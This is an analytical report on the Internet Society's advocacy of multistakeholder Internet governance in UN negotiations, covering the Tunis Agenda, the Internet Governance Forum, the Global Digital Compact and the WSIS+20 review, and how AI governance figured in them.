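# Internet Society advocacy of multistakeholder governance in UN debates over AI governance

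## The Internet Society and the dispute over who should govern the Internet

The Internet Society (ISOC) is a non-profit organisation that supports the technical development of the Internet and campaigns on how to govern it. ISOC wants governments, companies, civil society, academics and engineers to govern the Internet together, which supporters call the multistakeholder model. The main alternative is intergovernmental (or multilateral) governance, in which states negotiate and decide, and at most consult everyone else. Supporters of the two models have argued at the United Nations since the early 2000s, at first mostly about domain names and network addresses. Since 2023 they have had the same argument in UN negotiations on digital technology in general, including AI, where ISOC has used the case it first developed for the Internet.

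### ISOC and its money

Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn, who designed the protocols that join separate networks into one Internet, founded ISOC in 1992. The Internet Society (2026) reported 156,880 individual members, 79 organisation members and 124 chapters in its annual report for 2025. The Internet Society's *Form 990* (2025), its US tax return for 2024, lists 59 employees. A chapter can be a separate legal body. The Australian chapter is a non-profit that dates from 1996 and works under a charter agreement with ISOC, according to Internet Australia's *Board Activity and Engagement Report to Members of Internet Society of Australia* (2025). Chapters speak for themselves on AI and all other subjects.

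Much of ISOC's standing in technical debates comes from its tie to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of mostly volunteer engineers that writes the Internet's core standards. *The IETF-ISOC Relationship* (Camarillo and Livingood, 2020) describes a close but limited tie. Since 2018, an ISOC subsidiary has handled the IETF's administration. ISOC helps fund the subsidiary ($7.3 million in 2025), appoints the chair of the IETF's nominating committee and hears the last appeal in disputes over the standards process. The IETF appoints some of ISOC's trustees. ISOC as an organisation has no direct influence on what the standards contain.

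Most of ISOC's income comes from domain names. In 2002 it created the Public Interest Registry, a non-profit that runs the .org domain and whose results ISOC consolidates into its own accounts. The registry's *Annual Impact Report 2024* (2025) puts its 2024 net revenue at $104.2 million and its contribution to ISOC at $61 million. In 2025 the registry contributed $58.0 million, about 88% of the $66.2 million in unrestricted revenue that ISOC and its grant-making foundation received. Organisation members supplied roughly 1% of that revenue.

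These figures give little support to the suspicion that ISOC defends the multistakeholder model on behalf of its corporate members, whose dues contribute little to its budget. But ISOC depends on income from the domain name system, which is coordinated by a multistakeholder body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ISOC therefore has a financial interest in the arrangements it defends, and ICANN has some power over that interest. In 2020 ICANN blocked ISOC's plan to sell the registry to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, for $1.135 billion.

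### How a standard and a resolution come about

Anyone may join an IETF working group, and people take part as individuals, whoever employs them. Someone proposes a draft, the group argues about it on public mailing lists and at meetings, and the draft moves through stages set by the IETF's process rules. The group decides by "rough consensus" rather than majority vote, and a chair may gauge support by asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) traces this practice to the IETF's rejection of majority rule. The group has to address each objection, but may then go ahead even if the objector remains unpersuaded.

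Adopting a standard is voluntary. Network operators and software makers adopt one if they find it useful, and if too few do, the standard fails, however good the process behind it was.

UN member states work differently, as the General Assembly's 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) shows. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain and contributed to the review, describes the steps. The two co-facilitators, ambassadors from Kenya and Albania, heard from companies, civil society and engineers, published a first draft and revised it as negotiations went on. The third revision went through a silence procedure, under which a text stands unless a member state objects before a deadline. At least one state objected, which reopened several dozen paragraphs. Much the same happened to a fourth version, and the Assembly's president had to step in before states adopted the text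 without a vote.

Both the IETF and the UN diplomats sought consensus, so the contrast ISOC often draws between consensus and voting does not distinguish their procedures. They differ in whose objections count. Any engineer can object at the IETF, but none has a veto. At the UN, companies and charities can make their views known, but only a state can formally object to a draft under the silence procedure. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is not binding by itself, but a government can act on it by passing a law that companies in that country must obey, whereas the IETF has no way to compel compliance with its standards.

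The term "multistakeholder" covers much more than the IETF. *Why we need multistakeholder internet governance*, from CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain registries, describes a range with the IETF at one end and bodies that sort participants strictly by group at the other. According to Digital Watch's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), Carl Gahnberg of ISOC told a meeting in July 2025 that multistakeholder governance is a principle rather than a rigid model. That makes it adaptable, but also makes it hard to say what would count as failure.

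### One definition, two readings

Both camps appeal to the Tunis Agenda, a product of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). At the first WSIS meeting, in Geneva in 2003, governments could not agree on who should run the Internet and asked the UN Secretary-General for a working group. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the group's mandate included defining Internet governance and developing a common understanding of who has which role in it. The second meeting, in Tunis in 2005, produced the Agenda, which is held in the ITU's *World Summit on the Information Society* archive. Under its working definition of Internet governance, governments, business and civil society, "in their respective roles", develop and apply the shared principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes that shape how the Internet evolves and how people use it.

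Supporters of the multistakeholder model stress that the Agenda lists governments beside business and civil society without ranking them. Elsewhere in the document, states asked for a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels" and said the existing arrangements, in which the private sector leads daily operations, had worked well.

Supporters of intergovernmental governance stress the phrase "in their respective roles" because the next paragraph of the Tunis Agenda defines those roles. It describes authority over Internet-related public policy as "the sovereign right of States". It gives business an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society an important role "especially at community level". The Agenda recognizes the contributions of engineers and academics within these groups but gives them no separate role. It also calls for international management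 of the Internet to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic".

The text leans towards states on public policy and towards the people already doing the work on technical operation. It does not define the boundary between the two, which is the subject of most of the dispute. ISOC has not always been careful with the wording. A statement of February 2024 (Internet Society, 2024) presented the definition as a Tunis endorsement of shared principles and norms developed "through a multistakeholder process". That phrase is not in the definition, and the statement left out the reference to respective roles. ISOC's policy brief of November 2025 quotes the definition in full. Many in ISOC's camp would prefer looser roles anyway. NETmundial, a 2014 conference in São Paulo with 1,480 participants from 97 countries, agreed that roles and responsibilities should be flexible, depending on the issue.

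### Enhanced cooperation

In 2005 ICANN managed the root zone, the master record of top-level domains such as .com and .uk, under a contract with the US government, which gave the United States a role no other state had. The Tunis Agenda responded to objections to this arrangement by recognising a need for "enhanced cooperation" that would let governments carry out their roles in international Internet policy "on an equal footing", though not in day-to-day technical matters. The process was to start by early 2006 and involve all stakeholders. The Agenda named no body to run it, so governments could read "enhanced cooperation" as the promise of a new UN mechanism or as a request to existing organisations to work together better.

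In 2014 the US government asked for a plan to hand its oversight under the contract to the global community. *Internet Governance* (2016), an Internet Society paper on why the multistakeholder approach works, presents the response as a model case, citing more than 600 meetings and calls, over 32,000 mailing-list messages, and a proposal that governments in ICANN's advisory committee also endorsed. The contract ended in October 2016. This removed the most obvious inequality between states, but the dispute continued, partly because ICANN remains under US jurisdiction and partly because the demand had by then spread well beyond domain names.

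A first UN working group on enhanced cooperation ended without agreement in 2014. In December 2015 the General Assembly noted the "divergent views" of its members and ordered a second group, with 22 states and 20 members from business, civil society, the technical and academic communities and international organisations. Digital Watch's *CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2017) reported that the new group was firmly divided by its third meeting, in May 2017. Most developed countries and the industry representatives argued that enhanced cooperation was already happening and needed no new institution. Many developing countries and some civil society members said existing bodies were neglecting security, data protection, the dominance of platforms, the effect on jobs and the rise of AI, and wanted a UN mechanism where governments could address these issues. A proposed compromise would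 have created a track for governments at the UN's existing discussion forum, but it drew little support at first.

The group met five times and gave up in January 2018. In the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018), the Brazilian ambassador Benedicto Fonseca Filho attributed the failure to persistent differences over the nature, objectives and scope of the process. More meetings would probably not have helped, because the two sides disagreed about whether the promise of 2005 had already been kept, and a group that works by consensus cannot recommend a next step when one side denies that any is due.

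The split did not run neatly between states and everyone else. Richard Hill of the organisation IT for Change represented civil society in the group (Hill, 2018, *Comments regarding the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)*). In a separate article, *Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation On Public Policy Issues* (2018), Hill listed a wider digital divide, more spam and growing trouble with security and privacy, and reported the view that the current mechanisms were not working. Those trends count against the claim that existing bodies had these problems under control, though they do not prove that a UN body would have done better.

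### What the Internet Governance Forum may do

In Tunis, the states that wanted a new intergovernmental body also got the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting open to all groups. Under the Tunis Agenda, the IGF may discuss any public policy issue related to Internet governance, including those that no other body covers. It may share good practice, help developing countries take part, identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". It has no oversight role, does not replace existing organisations, is not involved in technical operations and cannot make binding decisions. It first met in Athens in 2006.

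The forum was provisional from the start, since the Agenda required a review within five years. The General Assembly extended its mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in December 2015, and states made it permanent in 2025. The 2015 resolution also ordered the second working group on enhanced cooperation, so each camp got something. More than 180 national, regional and youth forums have formed around the global one. ISOC's foundation has put over $2 million into such forums and into schools of Internet governance since 2020.

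The IGF is an open meeting with no power to make decisions. That suits those who think existing bodies decide well enough, but it is a poor substitute for a government that wanted a share in decisions. ISOC argues that the forum has influence through the opinions and practices participants take home, which is plausible but hard to measure.

### The case for the model, narrow and wide

The Internet Society's *Policy Brief* (2025) is the fullest recent statement of ISOC's position. It starts from the fact that the Internet consists of tens of thousands of interconnected networks run by companies, universities and governments, with no single actor in control. A decision about the Internet therefore has effect only if many independent operators carry it out. ISOC argues that people who helped to make a decision work harder to implement it, and that they bring knowledge officials lack. It also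 argues that rough consensus works better than voting, because a majority can ignore a minority, whereas people who seek consensus have to explain themselves and bargain. ISOC concludes that the multistakeholder model is "uniquely suited" to the Internet.

The brief acknowledges that the model has problems. Following so many forums takes time and money, which is hardest for unpaid volunteers and small developing countries. The rise of a handful of very large technology companies has also raised the question of how to keep business interests from dominating, and ISOC offers little in response beyond open processes and a diversity of voices. The brief mentions AI only in passing, as one of the newer subjects that crowd out older ones such as connecting rural areas.

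ISOC also has a yardstick for judging a process. The four attributes that it named at the UN in February 2024 go back to its 2016 paper, which attaches test questions to each:

- **Inclusiveness and transparency:** can the people whom a decision significantly affects take part, and do language, cost or membership rules keep them out?
- **Collective responsibility:** do participants share the aim of looking after a global public good?
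- **Effective decision-making and implementation:** have they agreed in advance on goals and on how they will decide, and can those who must carry out the result actually do so?
- **Collaboration through distributed and interoperable governance:** do separate organisations keep to their own jobs and coordinate where these overlap?

The Internet Society recommended the same attributes for governmental and multilateral bodies. A UN negotiation could do well on the first three while states kept the final say, so the attributes can improve either multilateral or multistakeholder governance without settling who makes the decisions.

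Advocates of the multistakeholder model make two different claims. The narrow one is that the model suits a network of independent operators. Singh (2016), who then headed ISOC's Asia-Pacific bureau, argued that bottom-up governance follows from the Internet's structure as a network of thousands of autonomous networks. The broad claim is that the model suits digital policy in general. ISOC told the UN in 2024 that the approach of the Tunis Agenda "can serve as an example" for digital cooperation and governance. In 2016 it had gone further, describing multistakeholder decision-making as practices that "can be applied almost anywhere", from fishing rights to land registries.

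ISOC tends to support both claims with the same list of conditions. In 2016 it wrote that the multistakeholder approach works best where decisions affect many scattered interests, where rights and responsibilities overlap across borders, where the issue needs several kinds of expertise, and where acceptance affects implementation. In 2025 it gave the same four conditions, plus interdependence and shared resources, as the reasons the model fits the Internet. But much of public policy, including climate policy, also meets these conditions. They therefore cannot show that the Internet is special, and if meeting them is enough to justify the model, the Internet is not a special case.

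The Internet's technical layer is distinctive because adoption is voluntary. A standard has no effect unless operators agree to use it, so leaving them out is impractical as well as unfair. This is a strong argument for protocols, addresses and routing, but it does not extend to data protection or the market power of platforms, where a legislature can compel a company to act and requiring the company's consent may block a remedy. According to a commentary from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, businesses liked the multistakeholder model because it limited government involvement, and the mainly Northern governments that favoured it did so because it gave mainly Northern businesses more room to innovate and prosper. The commentary says ISOC mostly sided with these businesses and governments.

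To support its broader claim, the Internet Society has to fall back on expertise and legitimacy, arguing that rules are better when the people who understand a technology and those who live with its effects have helped write them. Few governments would deny this in principle, but many would add that they can get both expertise and legitimacy by consulting these people while keeping the decision for themselves.

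## The Global Digital Compact negotiations, 2023–2024

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact (GDC), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. They consulted companies, engineers and civil society, then negotiated the text among themselves. The compact covers Internet access, data, human rights online and AI. The Internet Society (ISOC) made requests at almost every stage, so its requests can be compared with the outcome.

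### How states wrote the compact

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the compact in 2021, and Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* traces what followed. In 2023 the first two co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden, held eight thematic discussions, one of them on AI, while the office of Guterres's technology envoy collected written input. In May Guterres published a policy brief whose proposals included an annual Digital Cooperation Forum convened by the Secretary-General. Zambia's ambassador replaced Rwanda's in October. The co-facilitators published the Zero Draft on 1 April 2024, and states negotiated over it and later drafts until September.

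Outsiders could speak at consultations but could not take part in the negotiations. On 12 and 13 February 2024, around 50 governments and 50 other speakers gave three-minute statements in New York and online. One speaker, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who had sat on the UN working group that defined Internet governance before the Tunis summit, wrote in CircleID's *Digital Governance Discussion Group* (2024) that the consultation was not really a dialogue. CENTR's *Global Digital Compact and IG* (2024) makes the same complaint about the later sessions. No discussion or published summary followed the statements, so speakers could not tell what the co-facilitators had made of their advice. In *Key Takeaways from the U.N. Global Digital Compact Process*, Markovski (2024), ICANN's representative at the UN, blamed the General Assembly's rules of procedure more than the co-facilitators.

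Access became harder as the text neared agreement. The co-facilitators released Rev. 1 in May and Rev. 2 in June. On 12 July they sent Rev. 3 to member states under the silence procedure, with four days to object, and at least one state did. Civil society groups complained in Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that Rev. 3, unlike the earlier revisions, was not public. Yet ICANN (2024) explained the draft's wording in a post of 15 July, and the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024), a table of comments on the draft, has the same date. Organisations with good contacts could therefore lobby governments about a text that others had not seen.

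The Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism (2024), an alliance of 19 domain registries and similar bodies, said in a joint statement on 7 August that it still did not know how its input had affected any draft. The coalition spoke again on 22 August at the official consultation on Rev. 3, more than five weeks after states had blocked that text. Rev. 4 came out within a week. World leaders adopted the compact on 22 September as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader UN agreement.

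CENTR sees all this as a preference for intergovernmental negotiation, which it finds unsurprising in a UN process on highly politicised topics such as AI. AI probably explains less of this preference than CENTR suggests, because the rules of procedure that Markovski blames apply to any topic, and the 2005 argument over domain names was also political. Still, the subject may well have made states more protective of their role.

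### What ISOC asked for

The UN's 2023 call for input had a separate heading for AI regulation, which appears in *Global Digital Compact* (2023), a submission from the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital. The Internet Society's submission (2023) did not address that heading. It covered connecting people who were still offline, preventing Internet fragmentation, protecting encryption, and Internet governance. It asked for the compact to reaffirm the Tunis Agenda, and reaffirmed the Agenda's call for "enhanced cooperation", provided that all stakeholders took part in their respective roles.

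At the consultation of 13 February 2024, the Internet Society encouraged policymakers to embrace the multistakeholder model and asked for a meaningful part in shaping the Zero Draft. It did not mention AI. On 1 March it said that an "evolved" IGF should monitor how states carried out the compact and review their progress on commitments that included "governing emerging technologies for humanity". The Internet Society left out the words "including artificial intelligence", which the co-facilitators' outline had added at this point, but in effect it still asked for the IGF to review states' work on AI.

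Five days later, the Internet Society's *Written Submission to the Zero Draft* (2024) asked states to recognise the technical community as a key stakeholder group, to keep a commitment against fragmentation, and to strengthen the IGF rather than duplicate it. It also asked that the preamble reaffirm the Tunis Agenda and the declaration from the 2003 Geneva summit, but again did not mention AI.

The Zero Draft, annotated by Teleanu in *Global Digital Compact*, had an ambitious chapter on AI. States would create an International Scientific Panel on AI, which would report every six months and issue early warnings when necessary. They would hold an annual dialogue on AI governance with experts from business, civil society, universities, the technical community and government AI safety institutes. They would also ask the Secretary-General to set up a fund for AI and other emerging technologies,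 with a target of $100 million.

ISOC replied on 26 April with a line-by-line table, the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024), which has three comments on this chapter:

- The title should refer to AI alone, because the chapter discussed no other emerging technology.
- The list of existing efforts to make AI safe should include those of universities and civil society.
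- Definitions of AI, and any related guidance or frameworks, should not extend to the Internet, its infrastructure or its governance.

In the table, ISOC did not comment on who should sit on the panel or what the dialogue should be able to do. It was much tougher on the draft's final section, where it proposed deleting five paragraphs that would have led to a new digital office in the UN Secretariat and a General Assembly review of the compact every two years. ISOC wanted existing bodies such as the IGF to do this work instead, but it did not raise the same objection to the two new AI bodies. It commented on AI mostly to protect the Internet from rules made for AI, and said little about how to govern AI itself.

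In May the Internet Society objected that Rev. 1 gave the IGF too small a part in implementation, and asked for more rounds of consultation. But it accepted that most of the debate about the IGF's future belonged in WSIS+20, the General Assembly's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, in 2025. On 21 June it said that most of the debate on implementation belonged there too. This was a retreat from its position in March, when it wanted the compact itself to rely on the IGF for monitoring. In August it complained about late access to Rev. 3 and asked states to build on existing multistakeholder institutions. The Internet Society did not mention AI in its May, June or August statements.

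### "All things digital"

The Internet Society made its broadest claim of the negotiations in its June statement, telling the consultation that only a multistakeholder approach could "truly bridge the digital divide and govern all things digital". It gave no argument for this and instead discussed the merits of the IGF, which is only a discussion forum.

Taken literally, the claim is false, and ISOC's April table contains a counterexample. The Zero Draft listed the European Union's data protection regulation as a model for protecting privacy, and ISOC suggested adding the Council of Europe's Convention 108. States negotiated this treaty on personal data, and it binds those that join it. ISOC evidently thought that intergovernmental law could govern at least some digital matters well.

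It is easier to defend the more modest claim that states can make digital rules by themselves, but the rules will be worse. Kleinwächter argued for something close to this in February. The Tunis definition of Internet governance covers political as well as technical questions, so Kleinwächter thought it also suited AI, data and cybersecurity. Kleinwächter also argued that policies made behind closed doors will fail. The definition covers how people use the Internet, and therefore many AI services. It fits less well where a hospital or a bank runs an AI system on its own computers, and ISOC itself had asked for definitions of AI to exclude the Internet. Even where the definition applies, the old dispute over "respective roles" remains.

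ISOC's allies made a more careful, narrower case for the multistakeholder model. The coalition of registries, which includes ISOC's own Public Interest Registry, asked for an equal footing in policy decisions about managing the operational aspects of the Internet, a request that does not depend on any view about AI.

### What the final text contains

ISOC's side had one large success before states began to negotiate. The co-facilitators' Zero Draft omitted the Digital Cooperation Forum, which Guterres had proposed and which would have competed with the IGF. ISOC can claim only part of the credit, since almost nobody wanted the forum. CEPA's *Internet to the UN Hands Off*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, described support for it in 2023 as non-existent. The compact also recognises the technical community as a distinct stakeholder, which the Tunis Agenda did not. According to Markovski,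 Guterres and his technology envoy had earlier treated the technical community as part of civil society.

Paragraph 27, on Internet governance, changed several times. Rev. 2 endorsed "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches". Rev. 3 dropped that phrase and listed the groups that should take part, in accordance with their respective roles and responsibilities. The adopted *Global Digital Compact* keeps the list and says that Internet governance must continue to be "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It also reaffirms the outcomes of the Geneva and Tunis summits, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". The DNS Research Federation, which studies the domain name system, noted that this last phrase came back in Rev. 4. Each camp probably accepted the other's wording in exchange for keeping its own.

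ISOC staff reacted differently to the compromise. On an ICANN mailing list in late August, Rosas (2024), ISOC's director for partnerships and Internet development, called Rev. 4 "good enough" and thought postponing the dispute was the best available compromise. In *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, published on 24 September, Gaballa (2024) criticised the limited input from outsiders and the "diminished language" on multistakeholder governance. Gaballa, who had delivered ISOC's statements in February and March, was also disappointed to see the term "enhanced cooperation", which has no agreed definition. ISOC published the post with a note that it might not reflect ISOC's official views.

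The complaint about the definition is fair, but ISOC had reaffirmed the same phrase in 2023 and had asked states to reaffirm the Tunis Agenda, which contains it. The other camp also supported the Agenda. According to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024), the G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, wanted a clear reference to the World Summit and its outcome documents, as did Iran, Nigeria and Switzerland. ISOC had little reason to expect these governments to reaffirm only the parts of the Agenda that it liked.

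ISOC had proposed in March that the IGF monitor the compact, but states gave the review to the General Assembly. The compact calls the IGF the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing Internet governance and promises to support it. States kept the plan for a new UN digital office but replaced reviews every two years with a single review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in 2027. ISOC had more success with its later, smaller request, as states invited the WSIS+20 review to work out how the IGF and related forums could support implementation.

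The title of the compact's AI chapter mentions only AI, as ISOC had suggested, and the text no longer asks the panel to develop definitions. ISOC may have influenced either change, but the negotiations were closed, so it is impossible to tell. The wording of paragraph 50 is more important. It calls for "full and equal representation of all countries" but only for the "meaningful participation of all stakeholders". States committed themselves to a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, and left the details to an intergovernmental process that would consult other stakeholders, the same procedure that ISOC had found unsatisfactory in the compact.

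### Whose interests the model serves

The Indian organisation IT for Change spoke at the same February consultation as ISOC and wanted almost the opposite. IT for Change (2024) called for a clear separation of roles and powers between governments, companies and civil society, to prevent a "corporate takeover" of multilateral policymaking. It asked for a binding multilateral framework on how companies design, develop and use AI. It wanted a strong role for civil society alongside governments, but objected to companies sitting as equals with the public authorities that ought to regulate them.

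Bot Populi (2024), an online publication on digital justice, made this case at length in a commentary on Rev. 4, which Richard Hill reviewed. It calls the compact's approach "laissez-faire multistakeholderism", meaning the belief that open discussion among all interested parties will serve the public interest without any mechanism for settling conflicts between them. The compact does not define who may represent whom, so the largest technology companies can claim a seat in talks on data or AI. The commentary cites more than 21 global multistakeholder initiatives since 2000, on subjects such as AI, cybersecurity and trade, and argues that powerful countries and companies dominated them and that they produced only voluntary norms. It does not compare them with intergovernmental bodies, where powerful countries also tend to dominate. Its point about representation is harder to dismiss, because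 Gaballa, on the other side of the debate, also complained that the compact left each group's role in implementation unclear.

ISOC did not answer this criticism directly in its GDC statements, but its April table shows that it was not speaking only for large companies. In it, ISOC argued that "business as usual" would not connect the people who were still offline, and asked for more money for small and locally owned Internet providers. Its allies came closer to answering the criticism in *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024). About 39 people signed it in a personal capacity, including Vint Cerf, the Web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, and several former leaders of ISOC. They accepted that governments must deal with abuses, and that technical design cannot cure misinformation or inequality. But they were concerned that central control over technical matters would erode the Internet's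 basic architecture.

Like ISOC's own case for the multistakeholder model, this argument works best for the Internet's technical layer and does not easily apply to AI. Bot Populi argues that only the biggest companies can afford the computing power needed to develop the most demanding AI models. If so, a regulator can tell which companies to address.

The compact negotiations suggest a better reply for AI. Closed talks exclude companies, but they also exclude the civil society groups that IT for Change wants to strengthen, and a large company has more ways than those groups to reach a government in private. Markovski advised stakeholders to get their experts into national delegations for the next negotiation, which is easier for organisations with money and contacts. States could reduce that advantage by opening sessions and publishing drafts, without giving companies any share in the decision.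 APC took a similar middle position during the negotiations. It said that digital governance needs both multilateral and multistakeholder approaches, and asked for a stronger IGF and taxes on the largest technology companies.

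## The twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, 2025–2026

The IGF's ten-year mandate ran out in 2025, and states decided its future in the WSIS+20 review. The review ended on 17 December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) without a vote, as resolution A/RES/80/173. The resolution made the forum permanent, as ISOC had asked, and included four paragraphs on AI.

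### From outline to resolution

The co-facilitators began in mid-2025 with an Elements Paper, an outline of what the text might contain. They also set up the Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board, made up of people from outside government. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026), they drew its members from the IGF's two advisory bodies. In its *Reflections on the WSIS+20 Elements Paper* (2025), dated 25 July, the board collected the concerns of outside groups without trying to reconcile them.

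Four days later, the Internet Society's *Remarks Provided During the Follow-up WSIS+20 Informal Stakeholder Consultation Session* (2025) asked for a permanent IGF with sustainable funding. The remarks also asked states not to add to the summit's eleven action lines, which are the themes, such as infrastructure and cybersecurity, under which UN agencies follow up the summit. They mentioned AI once, alongside cloud computing and smartphones, as an advance that the existing framework had accommodated.

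The Zero Draft came next, and ISOC commented on it on 3 October. The co-facilitators released Rev. 1 on 7 November, and ISOC commented on 18 November. (These texts are separate from the GDC drafts of the same names.) Member states twice objected to later revisions under the silence procedure before reaching agreement. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) describes an unprecedented degree of coordination among outside groups during the review, which it credits partly to the sounding board, and calls for clearer rules on who sits on such a board.

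### ISOC's tables

The Internet Society's (ISOC's) *WSIS+20 Zero Draft Matrix* (2025) is a 40-page table that sets paragraphs of the draft beside ISOC's comments. ISOC marked each paragraph as positive, needing improvement or concerning. It rated the decision to make the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) permanent as positive and asked states to keep it. It judged that the paragraph on IGF funding needed improvement and supplied additional wording. It found a paragraph recalling the failed working group on enhanced cooperation concerning and wanted it deleted.

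Where it could, ISOC took replacement wording from texts that states had already accepted, such as the GDC and the outcome of the ten-year review in 2015. A government cannot easily reject wording it has agreed to before. The *WSIS+20 Zero Draft Matrix* from CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital governance, summarised the approach as a way to avoid reopening old arguments.

But earlier UN texts differ, so ISOC had to choose between them. For paragraph 104, it asked for the GDC's wording on Internet governance, which it quoted in full, with the phrase "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". For paragraph 108, it asked states to delete that phrase and follow a 2015 sentence that lacks it. The 2015 outcome discussed enhanced cooperation elsewhere, as ISOC acknowledged in its introduction. ISOC was reopening an old argument on this issue, and governments that wanted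 the phrase could also cite agreed language.

Paragraph 104 of the Zero Draft described the management of the Internet as including "multilateral, transparent, democratic and multi-stakeholder processes", and ended by rejecting "state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures". ISOC wanted the Global Digital Compact's wording, that Internet governance must continue to be "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", and asked states to keep the rejection. In Rev. 1 of the *Outcome document* (2025), the co-facilitators adopted the Compact's wording but dropped the rejection. ISOC welcomed the new wording in November and did not ask states to restore the rejection. It had cited no earlier UN text for the rejection, so it had no precedent to hold states to.

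The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Revision 1 (Rev. 1) Matrix* (2025) is shorter, and some chapters and members endorsed it. The Zero Draft had mentioned barriers to taking part in "global digital governance", and the co-facilitators had changed "global" to "international". In the matrix, ISOC asked for "global" in this paragraph and in another on cooperation, because "international" traditionally refers to cooperation between governments. But it also asked states to retain a sentence about "international cooperation among all stakeholders", so it did not apply the distinction strictly.

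### One paragraph on AI

The Internet Architecture Board, an IETF committee that oversees the architecture behind the IETF's standards, had already objected to the Elements Paper's treatment of AI more sharply than ISOC ever did. CADE's *IAB submits input to the WSIS+20 Elements Paper* reports that the board found five paragraphs on AI too multilateral. The board argued that fast-moving technologies need adaptive governance in which all groups take part, and wanted civil society, academics and engineers fully included in any framework for AI. It also said that AI, data and Internet governance overlap, and that the IGF was uniquely suited to discussing them together.

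AI's rapid development is a good reason to avoid rules that are hard to change. It is a weaker reason to share decisions with companies and engineers, because a national regulator with the right powers can also revise its rules quickly. AI's overlap with the Internet is a better argument for discussing AI at the IGF, though only part of AI overlaps with the Internet.

ISOC itself asked for a change to paragraph 98 of the Zero Draft, a single sentence in which states would "reaffirm the approach" to international AI governance that they had adopted in the GDC. The sentence did not mention who should take part. ISOC marked it as needing improvement and asked for wording from paragraph 50 of the GDC, which calls for the "meaningful participation of all stakeholders". It said that the GDC better reflected the participation of all countries and the importance of AI governance "being multistakeholder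 in nature".

That explanation goes further than paragraph 50, which reserves equal representation for countries. The compact uses the phrase "multi-stakeholder in nature" in a different paragraph, to describe Internet governance. ISOC's wording would have mentioned other stakeholders without making them equal to states. ISOC welcomed the paragraph before this one, which acknowledged the growing importance of AI, and did not comment on the four that followed.

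The co-facilitators did not take up the request, and the sentence reappeared unchanged as paragraph 81 of Rev. 1. ISOC did not repeat the request, and its November table has no section on AI between those on data governance and Internet governance. ISOC described the table as covering only its priorities, so AI governance was evidently not one of them at that point. Its only edit related to AI added data models to a mention of open AI models in a passage on digital public goods.

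Paragraph 84 of the final version is weaker than either draft. States merely "note the approaches" to AI governance in the GDC, and the words ISOC wanted are missing. Three paragraphs later, they welcome a Global Dialogue on AI Governance "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", but that phrase was already in Rev. 1 and describes who will attend one UN meeting, not how to govern AI in general. Still, ISOC lost little in practice, because paragraph 50 of the GDC stands whether or not states repeat it.

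According to Global Partners Digital, the dispute among states over AI was mostly about resources. The G77 wanted stronger commitments on training and technology transfer. The European Union and others wanted to keep the summit's framework technologically neutral and leave AI governance to the approach in the Global Digital Compact. In Rev. 1, states would have asked the Secretary-General to set up an AI research programme and a fellowship for government officials. In the resolution, they instead asked an existing group of UN agencies to map current training, address the gaps (partly through such schemes), and report to the first Global Dialogue in 2026.

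The Internet Society had also defended technological neutrality in a 2025 contribution to the IGF's advisers. This position fits its view that the summit's framework can absorb new technologies without new action lines. But it had a drawback for an organisation that wanted that framework at the centre of UN digital policy, because the less states wrote into it about AI, the more of the subject they left to the new bodies promised in the GDC.

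### ISOC's requests and the result

| ISOC's request | Resolution A/RES/80/173 |
|---|---|
| Make the IGF permanent | Granted (paragraph 99) |
| Predictable IGF funding, shaped with existing funders, including ISOC | Partly granted: states invite the Secretary-General to propose "sustainable funding" but give existing funders no role (103) |
| Delete the references to enhanced cooperation | Refused: both remain (91 and 92) |
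| Replace "international" with "global" | Refused in both places (5 and 16) |
| Keep the rejection of state-controlled Internet architectures | Refused: only a pledge to address the risks of fragmentation remains (90) |

The Zero Draft already included the decision to make the IGF permanent, so ISOC did not have to overcome opposition from the drafters. The EU and others supported the decision, and so did the sounding board, according to CADE's *The Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board calls for greater transparency*. ISOC helped build and defend that consensus, but nobody can measure how much it contributed.

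Two changes between the Zero Draft and Rev. 1 that the table leaves out favoured ISOC's position. Rev. 1 added the GDC's formula on Internet governance and a mention of the guidelines from NETmundial+10, a 2024 conference on how to run multistakeholder processes. ISOC had criticised the omission of those guidelines. Both changes used existing wording or documents, which suggests that ISOC's method worked when no large group of states had a reason to resist. It failed on enhanced cooperation, where states had disagreed for twenty years.

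### The G77 and a place for governments

Global Partners Digital reports that G77 members saw a "governance deficit", in which governments and industry in the Global North increasingly shape decisions that affect developing countries. This concern was strongest in the debates on the multistakeholder approach and the IGF. Late in the negotiations, states discussed creating a governmental segment at the forum. The EU and others argued for maintaining multistakeholder principles. The negotiators settled on paragraph 101, which asks the IGF to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders".

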